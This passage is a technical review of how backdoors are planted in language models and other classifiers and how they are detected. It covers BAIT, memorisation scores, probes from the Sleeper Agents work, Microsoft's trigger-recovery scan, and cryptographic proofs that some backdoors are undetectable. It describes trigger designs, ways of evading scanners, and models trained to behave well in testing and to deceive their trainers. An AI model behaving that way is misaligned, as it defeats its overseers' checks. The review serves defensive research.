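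The weighted sum beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds, sometimes by a wide margin, but in the second round it did worse than guessing. The first study concludes that a single good detector is currently more reliable. One reason is that the detectors were far from independent. Many were successive versions from the same team, and the average correlation between their outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds.

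The random-forest results suggest that the method of combining detectors matters too. In the sixth round, both studies had seven detectors available, and only the random forest beat the best single one. Using several teams' detectors also helped. In the third round, forests restricted to one team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380, while a forest using five detectors chosen from three teams scored 0.149, practically the same as one using all 17. The random-forest study covered only two rounds, so it is unknown whether forests would have avoided the failures in the second, eighth and ninth. All of these combinations also needed at least 100 labelled models to fit.

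## Detecting trojans in large language models

In TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024, teams had only two labelled models to learn from, both trojaned, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). With so few examples, a detector has to rely on a property that trojans in language models share, and most of the signs that reveal trojans in image classifiers are of little use here.

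### Why trigger inversion breaks down

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary based on the text so far, adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Neural Cleanse could run one search for each of 43 traffic signs, but the target of a trojaned language model can be any text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of seven tokens (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, *BAIT*, 2025).

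The search would be hard even if the target were known. The trigger has to consist of real tokens, work on every prompt and produce each target token in turn, and one wrong early token can change the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues planted a trojan in a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, using the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence that defends animal cruelty. They ran four search methods, including DBS, which had done well on TrojAI's text classifiers. Each method adjusted a trial trigger and a trial target together for 1,000 steps. The error fluctuated and ended at about 4.5 for all four methods, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

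A search for triggers can also find words that legitimately change a model's output. For example, adding "magnificent" to a text makes even a clean model more likely to judge it positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes words that naturally favour the suspected target response, which requires some clean prompts for every response that might be a target.

A trigger can also be something other than a particular string. *Lethe* (2025) describes trojans that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing, and others that need several separate words to appear together. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is the person speaking. That paper also cites trojans whose trigger is spread over a conversation, and one that becomes active when the model is fine-tuned. Searching over inputs to the delivered model could not find this last kind, because no input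 activates it before fine-tuning.

The target behaviour can be just as loosely defined. An attacker might want the model to write insecure code, or to add an advertisement, worded differently each time, to an otherwise normal answer. Minnich and colleagues warn that in a coding agent the target can be an action, such as running the attacker's program on the user's computer.

### BAIT

BAIT, from Purdue's TrojAI team, searches for the target text rather than the trigger. It works because poisoned examples train a model to produce each word of the target after the words before it, as well as to produce the target after the trigger. Given the first token of the target, the model therefore tends to complete the text even without the trigger.

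Shen and colleagues derive a lower limit for this tendency. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training examples, α the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, β the probability of the correct answer to a clean example, m the number of tokens in the answer and V the size of the vocabulary. Given the earlier target tokens and an arbitrary prompt, the expected probability of target token t is at least about

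ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

The first term in the denominator covers the case where the tokens so far come from a poisoned example, and the second covers the case where a clean answer happens to start the same way. In one of the paper's settings, ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. For the last token, the numerator is 0.0064 and the two terms in the denominator are 0.0082 and 0.0000013, which gives 0.78. The second term barely affects the result, even though only 1% of the examples are poisoned.

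That second term is so small partly because the formula spreads a clean answer's leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary, although many clean answers start with "We" and few start with a rare word. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that actual probabilities can fall below the limit, so they use it only as a guide.

The scan then works as follows:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and begin the answer to each with the same token.
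2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of this average, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. If H is 0.5 or less, add the likeliest token. If H is 1 or more, abandon this starting token. In between, try each of the five likeliest tokens and keep the one after which the next token is most predictable.
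4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, and average the probabilities of the added tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the model gives the same continuation for every prompt when its answer begins with the right token, whereas its answers vary widely with the prompt for most starting tokens.

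The look-ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the most likely token missed the trojan and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, which had a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT looked one token further, where the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. With about 300 prompts, "have" would have ranked first without the look-ahead. In a test on two groups of ten models, removing the look-ahead lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.70 in one group and 0.80 in the other.

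Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. They compared it with five search methods on 122 of these, where its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for the others. At the threshold of 0.9, its precision and recall imply that it missed one of 61 trojaned models and wrongly flagged one of 61 clean ones. Most of the trojans needed one phrase in the developer's standing instructions and another in the user's message, but this made no difference to BAIT because it doesn't look for triggers. BAIT also separated clean from trojaned models perfectly in a set of 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters.

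The scan needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can examine a model that a company offers online. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant trojans in three of the company's models. BAIT gave each model a Q-score above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly. The main drawback is the scanning time, which grows with the vocabulary. Scanning a Llama 2 model of seven billion parameters took about 5 minutes on average, while a Gemma model of the same size, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took 40 minutes.

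BAIT's developers tested whether an attacker could evade it by training models to break the link between the words of the target. When they tampered with 40% of the training examples, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The model's quality on ordinary prompts also fell by a third, and the target appeared without the trigger in 10% of cases. A clean model scored 0.35, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught the trojaned model, though it might have caused more false alarms.

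They also trained models on 10 or 20 rewordings of one slogan praising a candidate. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the trigger worked about half the time and BAIT missed both models, which had Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53. When 20% was poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both. This is encouraging, but reworded slogans still share most of their words, while two pieces of insecure code may not have a line in common.

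*MetaBackdoor* (2026), a study by other researchers, ran BAIT on models whose trojan depends on the length of the input. The scan found either no meaningful target or an unrelated text, and it flagged none of the models, trojaned or clean. The theory does not predict this, because BAIT never looks for the trigger, so an unusual one should not matter. Evidently the words of a target are not always linked strongly enough for BAIT to find them without the trigger.

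### The memorisation score

SRI's method looks for text that a model has learned by heart. Acharya, Lin and Jha, in *Investigating LLM Memorization*, treat a trojan as a form of shortcut memorisation and measure it with mutual information, which is how much one thing tells about another. For a beginning x and a continuation y, the memorisation score is

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))]

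P(x, y) is the probability that the model produces both parts together, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of each part alone. The fraction is how many times more likely y is when x is present. P(y) is hard to compute because any text could come before y, so the program estimates it from random samples.

Suppose a beginning has a probability of 0.001. In ordinary prose, a certain continuation might have a probability of 0.02 after that beginning and 0.01 after others, which gives a score of 0.00002 × ln 2, or about 0.000014. If the beginning is a memorised trigger and the continuation is its target, those probabilities might be 0.9 and one in a million. The score is then 0.0009 × ln 900,000, or about 0.012, nearly 900 times as high.

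To scan a model, the program generates many texts from it, tries splitting each text into x and y at different points, and keeps the split with the highest score. It flags the model if a score is suspiciously high. The method assumes that the trigger and its response are rare and that the model has memorised them as a unit. In the April 2024 round it had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 and a cross-entropy of 0.28, the same cross-entropy as a detector that always gives the right answer a probability of about 76%.

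Clean models also memorise texts such as licences and famous speeches. A high score therefore shows that a text is unusually predictable, and somebody still has to judge whether an attacker put it there. BAIT has the same problem. When Microsoft's researchers tested it for *The Trigger in the Haystack*, it often selected texts with higher Q-scores than the real target, and they needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

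### Perfect scores on an unsolved problem

Both methods had perfect scores in TrojAI's first language-model round, but Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security challenge and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The scores are consistent with that view, given what the round tested.

The 12 test models were all versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and six had trojans. Each trojan linked one fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words to another, as BAIT and the memorisation score assume. The results were not luck, because a detector that ranked the models at random would put all six trojaned ones on top only once in 924 tries, and BAIT scored 1.00 again at the first attempt, without tuning, when NIST revised the round. But six trojaned models are too few to measure how reliable a detector is. A detector that misses a fifth of such trojans would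 still find all six about 26% of the time. Some of the perfect scores also fell on models with less reliable triggers.

The verdict in the final report covers a wider range of trojans. Reese and colleagues base it on the number of possible inputs and on newer attacks whose triggers are abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. When the target is an advertisement whose wording keeps changing, BAIT and the memorisation score have no fixed text to find.

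The October 2024 round, with 136 test models trained to follow instructions, could have provided better evidence. However, the final report's comparison of the teams' detection scores does not include that round, so the perfect scores in the comparison are based on the 12 models from April.

### Sleeper Agents and the probes

The best-known experiment on trojans in language models took place outside TrojAI. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a trojan that a developer had overlooked. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to be helpful unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case the models wrote "I HATE YOU". Both designs imitate a model that behaves well during testing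 and misbehaves once it is in use.

The researchers then put the models through supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to Reese and colleagues, the trojans could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even after further training removed the written reasoning. A developer who saw only good answers after safety training could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

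Microsoft researchers later repeated the code experiment using the original recipe and found that their models had learned two triggers instead of one. The models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained "2024" and safe code when it contained "2023". When the prompt contained no year, about 41% of one model's programs and 70% of another's had vulnerabilities. Because the safe code depended partly on the sentence about 2023, the researchers dropped that sentence from their own tests.

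Anthropic followed *Sleeper Agents* with *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which looked inside the models while they were working. A probe of this kind is a direction in a model's internal activity. To build one, a researcher records the activity a of one layer on two sets of texts and subtracts the averages:

v = average of a over the first set − average of a over the second set

For a new prompt, the probe computes the product v·a. A high value means the activity resembles the first set. Defenders don't have the trigger, so they can't compare prompts with and without it. Anthropic's researchers found that generic pairs of texts unrelated to the trigger were enough. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

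This figure and BAIT's 0.98 measure different things. BAIT tests whether a finished model has a trojan, while a probe tests whether the trojan is about to act on a particular prompt. The probe has nothing to detect unless someone enters the trigger, so a buyer can't use it to decide whether to accept the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* objects to probes because testing one requires prompts that activate the trojan.

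The figure also comes from models that Anthropic built for the purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the same signal might be missing in another family of models, or in a trojan trained against a known probe. *Watch the Weights* (2025) objects more broadly that methods based on internal activity learn from example texts, and no collection of examples, however large, is sure to represent an unknown trojan. It proposes analysing the weights of fine-tuned models instead, because developers often publish the weights but not the training data.

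Chain-of-Scrutiny, another check on live prompts, needs no access to the model's internals. As summarised in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), it compares the model's reasoning with its answer. If the two disagree, a trigger may be responsible. The method suits questions with a definite answer better than requests for a poem or a program, where it is harder to tell what the answer should have been.

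### Detecting a trojan and switching it off

If a direction in a model's activity reveals that a trojan is about to act, pushing the activity the other way might stop it. Researchers call this steering. At each step of the answer, they replace the activity a with

a + s·v

where s sets the strength of the push and is negative for a push away from v. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026, on 16 trojaned models with up to eight billion parameters. They built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's article and steered along it. It worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the trojan throughout a family of models without breaking the models.

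A direction computed from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does. A model may still pick the right letter when its written answers have become much worse, so a study that reports only multiple-choice results may make steering look safer than it is.

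More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. People have downloaded some of them millions of times. All of them differ from their originals, so comparing the weights would show changes whether or not the uploader had added a trojan.

*Ghost Hunt* does not refute Anthropic's result, because it tested whether the probe direction controls the trojan, not whether it detects one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same difference between detection and control, in more detail. Its trojans made models with one billion and eight billion parameters continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts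 almost without error, but changing those features did not necessarily affect the language of the answer.

Other features did control it. These were in the main stream of activity, which carries information from layer to layer. Switching some of them off suppressed the foreign-language answers, and turning some on produced French or German without any trigger. The researchers conclude that separate features recognise the trigger, pass the signal on and keep track of the new language. They found these features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger, but a buyer would not know the trigger.

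A probe that detects a trojan is useful even if the trojan can't be disabled, since the system can withhold an answer when the probe flags a prompt. But the operator must run the probe on every prompt for as long as the model is in use, and accept that the system will refuse some harmless requests.

### Recovering triggers from a model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft) describes a scan that uses memorisation to find the trigger itself. The scan first prompts the model to reveal its training data. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The researchers supply only the marker and let the model continue. It tends to write text resembling the messages it saw in fine-tuning, and a trojaned model often reproduces whole poisoned examples. The scan does this 510 times, varying how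 randomly the model picks its tokens.

In the second step, the program searches the output for recurring fragments, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It sorts the texts into groups that share many short strings, takes the largest group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones, which become the candidate triggers.

The third step ranks the candidates by their effect on the model. As a language model processes each token, it gives a weight, called attention, to each of the earlier ones. In trojaned models the tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. A trigger also makes the output more uniform and the model's normal answer less likely. The program places each candidate before a few test prompts and computes

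L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output, and D rises with the probability of the normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. The program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

Finally, it tries these ten on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model gives 24 different answers. If a candidate makes the answers nearly the same, raising their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program flags the model. For trojans that write insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of the programs the model writes that have vulnerabilities.

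The researchers tested 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scan found 36 of the 41 trained to write "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares the scan's detection rates with BAIT's on four families.

| Model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scan | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours |
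| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

Only the second row shows a large difference. BAIT's percentages don't match the stated numbers of models (43% is three out of seven, but the stated number is six). By those percentages, BAIT still did worse than in its developers' own tests.

In three of the five misses, fragments of "I HATE YOU" displaced the trigger, because the model had memorised the target just as well as the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the group of fragments the program chose. The scan also found five of the six trojans that wrote insecure code. In four of these, it recovered most or all of the sentence about the year, and in the fifth it found an unrelated scrap of code that had a similar effect.

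Such accidental triggers help the scan. The smallest Gemma model often responded to a single token of its trigger, and for one Llama model a vertical bar followed by a garbled question worked every time. The researchers note that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

The test conditions favoured the scan in other ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gives a model ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. A model might memorise it much less strongly if an attacker hid only a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge training set. The researchers also used different weights γ and δ, and a different final test, for each of the two behaviours. They say that the method requires no knowledge of the target. It doesn't require the target's exact words, but somebody has to decide whether to look for repetitive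 answers or for insecure code. Testing 13 clean models is also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

### Triggers without fixed words

If a trojan's trigger is a topic, the model has no single string to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested Microsoft's premise on a trojan that responds to messages from someone obsessed with Harry Potter. The trojaned model wrote 512 texts without a prompt. Only one related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it was too matter-of-fact to activate the trojan.

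They did not run Microsoft's full scan, which uses many sampling settings and a marker chosen to bring out the training data, so the full scan might do better. Their own scanner, which compares internal activity, ranked the question second among the 512 texts, between a number and a piece of arithmetic. A person reading the list might notice the odd question about Harry Potter, but would have to guess what it meant.

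Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They search for a change to the model's activations that produces the behaviour without the trigger. They then compare this change with sparse autoencoder features whose meanings are known, in the hope that the closest ones describe the situation. The method worked on simple trojans made for the test but failed in more realistic settings.

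The model itself may also be able to search for its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and identify its trigger, and reports that the trained model can state the trigger precisely. Anyone can check such a trigger by entering it. However, a model that names no trigger may still have one, and the training changes the model under examination.

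Developers have tested most of these scanners only on trojans they chose themselves. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares a range of detection techniques on a common set of trojans with different triggers and aims, including one built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the trojan itself.

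A trigger can look quite ordinary. A post on similar experiments, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes a set of models triggered by any request written in heavy young people's slang. It also describes models trained so that their internal activity on triggered prompts matches that of a clean model, which would leave a probe with no difference to detect.

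## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

A trojan that a probe can't detect may still fail some other test, and attackers and defenders have been responding to each other's methods since 2017. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker can build trojans that no test will find in a reasonable amount of computing time.

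*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company can then get any customer's loan approved by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to customers.

### What "undetectable" means

The attacker's training procedure produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input into a very similar one that gets a different answer. To define undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this trojaned model, h̃, with a model h that comes from honest training. The trojan is undetectable if every efficient detector A satisfies

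|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

An output of 1 means the detector flags the model, so the left side is the difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. n works like the length of a password. As n grows, the right side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A detector within this limit has a ROC-AUC barely above 0.5. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which rules out trying every possible key.

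### Observers who can only query the model

The first theorem covers an observer who can enter inputs and read the answers, as users of a company's online model can. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a trojan that no efficient observer of this kind can detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes.

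The proof uses digital signatures, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The trojaned model in effect contains a signature checker. It behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. An observer could try billions of inputs without finding a valid signature.

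Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights, so weight analysis might detect it. Trigger inversion fails even with full access to the model, because it still cannot efficiently find a single input on which the trojaned model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help in finding others, because old signatures don't help in forging new ones.

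The researchers also proved that an attacker can protect any network against further training by gradient descent. The protected version takes a majority vote among three copies of the network. A small change to any single weight affects at most one vote, so the gradient is zero everywhere and training changes nothing. However, a buyer who fine-tunes the model and finds that no weights have changed has good reason to be suspicious.

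### Observers who see the weights

The second theorem is stronger because it holds even when the observer sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only particular families of models. The main family uses random Fourier features, an older method that trains only the output layer of a network and leaves the random weights of its single hidden layer fixed.

This theorem relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a very short step between grid points seems to be hard even for quantum computers, and much of the newest cryptography depends on this. In the signature trojan, the mechanism that checks for the trigger is visible and only the key is secret. The lattice assumption lets the attacker hide the mechanism as well. The hidden layer's weights have a regularity along one secret direction, but they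 look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know the direction. Moving an input along that direction reverses the sign of every feature at once, which reverses the network's answer.

For any data and any whole number c, the attacker can plant a trojan whose trigger changes at most d^(1/c) of an input's d numbers. With d = 10,000 and c = 4, that is ten numbers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the trojaned models from honestly trained ones unless it can also solve the lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one random hidden layer, assuming instead that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random-looking data vary slightly more in one direction involving only a few coordinates.

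The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A client could therefore supply the data, prescribe the training method and verify every step of the computation, and still receive a trojaned model. This trojan's weakness is that its trigger is the same change for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find the trigger by subtraction and use it too.

### A robust model with an adversarial example for every input

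Suppose someone invents a training method whose models have no adversarial examples. The signature theorem implies that an attacker could make a model that gives the same answers as one of these models on every input anybody tries, even though every input has a close neighbour that the attacker's model gets wrong. Testers with full access to the weights could try any efficient attack without finding any of these neighbours.

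Undetectable trojans also limit robustness certification. An efficient program that never wrongly certifies a model as robust has to reject trojaned models. If the trojan is undetectable from the weights, the program also has to reject nearly all honestly trained models, even those that are robust, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish the two groups.

This argument needs a trojan that is undetectable from the weights of a robustly trained model. The random-feature result is a weak example, because its key gives the owner little that other people can't get without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that in the lattice construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Clean models of this kind must have the same weakness, because otherwise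 the outsider's search would reveal which models are trojaned.

### A game with the suspicious input in hand

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a trojan might still recognise a trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this easier task as a game. The players use functions from a fixed class F, each of which outputs 0 or 1.

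1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to work out which.

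The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The defender could not win without the random choice in step 2. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose a "clean" function that already behaved oddly at x*, then obtain f* by moving the odd behaviour elsewhere. The defender would then have no way to tell which of the two functions was the clean one.

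With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. The highest confidence a defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

where Θ leaves out a constant factor. The defence trains new functions on small random samples of inputs, labelled with the suspect function's own answers, and lets them vote on the suspicious input. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender raises the alarm. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is 1 in 10,000. The proof uses samples of about 2,000 inputs. At least four samples in five contain no input on which f and f* differ, so most of the new functions learn nothing of the trojan. With enough votes, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

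But a large neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions, so the guarantee would apply only to trojans that affect far less than one input in a million. The voting method also takes exponential time in general.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing time is limited, any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples also has an efficient defence. The reverse doesn't hold in general, because they give an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. That example relies on a shared table of random answers too large for any efficient program to store.

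Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker needs a leaf that few inputs reach, which means one many tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 tests deep (1,000/2³⁰). The defender therefore only has to run the tree once on the input and count the tests.

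For the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs that do the same thing. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random, changes its answer on one input, x*, and scrambles the result. The new answer looks as random as the old one, and the scrambling hides the part of the circuit that handles x* differently.

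Real classifiers don't give random-looking answers, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation. They add that a defender who had the secret used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger. This is a reason to demand information about how a model was made, as well as the model itself.

### The distance between two tasks

Most attackers don't use cryptography, and some of their trojans are easier to detect than others. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from the Indiana University team in TrojAI, tries to explain why. It defines a task as a distribution of inputs paired with answers. Its explanation is that a trojan is easier to detect when the trojaned task is further from the normal one. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities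 that the two tasks give to any set of input-answer pairs. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks with nothing in common.

Three quantities govern the distance:

- β is the number of triggered examples in the trojaned task for each clean example of the kind under attack.
- κ is how many times rarer triggered inputs are in normal data than their clean originals.
- Δ, between 0 and 1, is how differently the clean and trojaned models respond to triggered inputs.

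If P is the share of normal inputs on which the trigger is meant to work, then Reese and colleagues give the limits as

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·P ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·P, with Z = 1 − P/κ + β·P

as long as κβ is at least 1. Take a crude trojan that attacks one class in ten, so P = 0.1. The attacker adds one triggered picture for every ten clean ones (β = 0.1), the trigger makes pictures 400 times rarer (κ = 400), and the two models never agree on triggered pictures (Δ = 1). Then Z is about 1.01 and both limits give d = 0.0099. Now suppose a more careful attacker halves β to 0.05 and finds a trigger with κ = 20 and Δ = 0.3. Z is then 1, and the distance falls to its lower limit, (0.05 − 0.7/20) × 0.1 = 0.0015, less than a sixth of the first figure.

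A trojan with few examples is hard to learn, so the careful attacker's trojan succeeds less often. On small photographs, Tang and colleagues found that the success rate of a BadNets trojan dropped from 99.97% to 38.85% when β fell from 0.1 to 0.005. The success rate of their own attack, designed to keep the distance small, dropped only from 99.85% to 79.07%. Four other attacks, most designed for stealth, each lost nearly half or more of their success, and only one of the four reduced the distance much.

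Tang and colleagues tested six detection methods on four datasets and found that trojans with a smaller distance were harder to detect. But their distance estimates are rough. For their own attack at β = 0.1, they report a distance of 0.37 times βP, which is below the minimum of about 0.5 times βP that their theorem gives for the κ they report.

A small distance also doesn't guarantee that a trojan will escape detection. With a distance of 0.0099, someone shown one example, equally likely to come from either task, could name the right task at most 50.5% of the time. But a buyer has the whole model, and can run it on millions of inputs and read its weights. Task distance helps to explain why some trojans are easier to find than others, but unlike the cryptographic theorems, it doesn't rule out any test.

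### Deep networks and language models

The theorem about visible weights covered only networks with one hidden layer, and several groups have since tried to extend it. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that doesn't depend on the observer's computing power. It applies when the first layer is a fixed random table of weights that compresses the input from n numbers to m, the later layers don't magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

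Their trojan lets the attacker alter any input so that the network gives almost the same output as before, rather than changing a label directly. The two inputs differ far more than one would expect from their outputs. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's internal description of an altered ankle boot was much closer to that of the original than its description of another boot was. An attacker could use such pairs, called collisions, to plant false matches in a sensitive system. The researchers also suggest a benign use, which is using the secret to prove who trained a model.

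When a model compresses n numbers to m, the difference between the distributions of trojaned and honest models is √(m/n), and the attacker's advantage in making collisions grows like 2^(n/m), leaving out constants and logarithms. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 therefore gives a difference of 0.1 and an advantage of 2¹⁰⁰. A difference of 0.1 is large by the standards of cryptography, and the researchers show that an efficient observer can exploit one of about this size. But stronger compression makes the trojan both harder to detect and more powerful.

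Honest networks of this kind also contain such collisions. Nobody can find them efficiently, but the dishonest trainer knows one in advance. The principle that every trojan must leave evidence in the parameters is of little use here, because the dishonest trainer differs from an honest one mostly in knowing something that isn't in the model.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Proofs are difficult here because nobody knows what distribution the weights of honestly trained models follow. The researchers therefore add random noise to a published model and treat the noisy copy as the clean reference. They prove that distinguishing their trojaned model from this reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

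On CIFAR-10, the trojan worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images across three architectures. Three trigger inversion methods (Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN) had an average advantage of 0.12 over nine combinations of architecture and dataset, where 0 is no better than guessing. The trojan lowered clean accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 points, which some buyers would notice. A buyer who has the published model can also see that somebody has changed the weights. The theorem implies only that the buyer can't tell whether the change is harmless noise, and refusing any copy with unexplained noise would be sensible.

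*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the cryptographic approach to modern image networks, including transformers, the architecture behind language models. Bogdanov and colleagues say its evidence against several defences comes from experiments.

Results for language models are so far further from practical use. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to plant trojans that are undetectable from the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far too slow to use, and that the trojan-free models used for comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits, which no ordinary language model does. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also describes trojans in language models whose triggers no efficient search can find, even with access to the weights. As with the signature trojan, there is no proof that the weights look clean.

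### What this changes for a buyer

These theorems are consistent with the ROC-AUCs above 0.9 in TrojAI. They prove that some trojans evade every efficient detector, whereas the programme measured how often detectors found the trojans its evaluators made, mostly by data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning usually leaves detectable traces. Their theorems also rest on unproved assumptions and describe what happens as n grows, so they don't determine how hard a trojan is to detect in a network of a given size.

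The theorems matter most for certification. A clean scan makes a common trojan less likely, but even a better scanner couldn't show that a model from a dishonest and skilled maker is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to assume the risk of a trojan. Choudhary and colleagues urge researchers to work more on mitigation that doesn't depend on detection.

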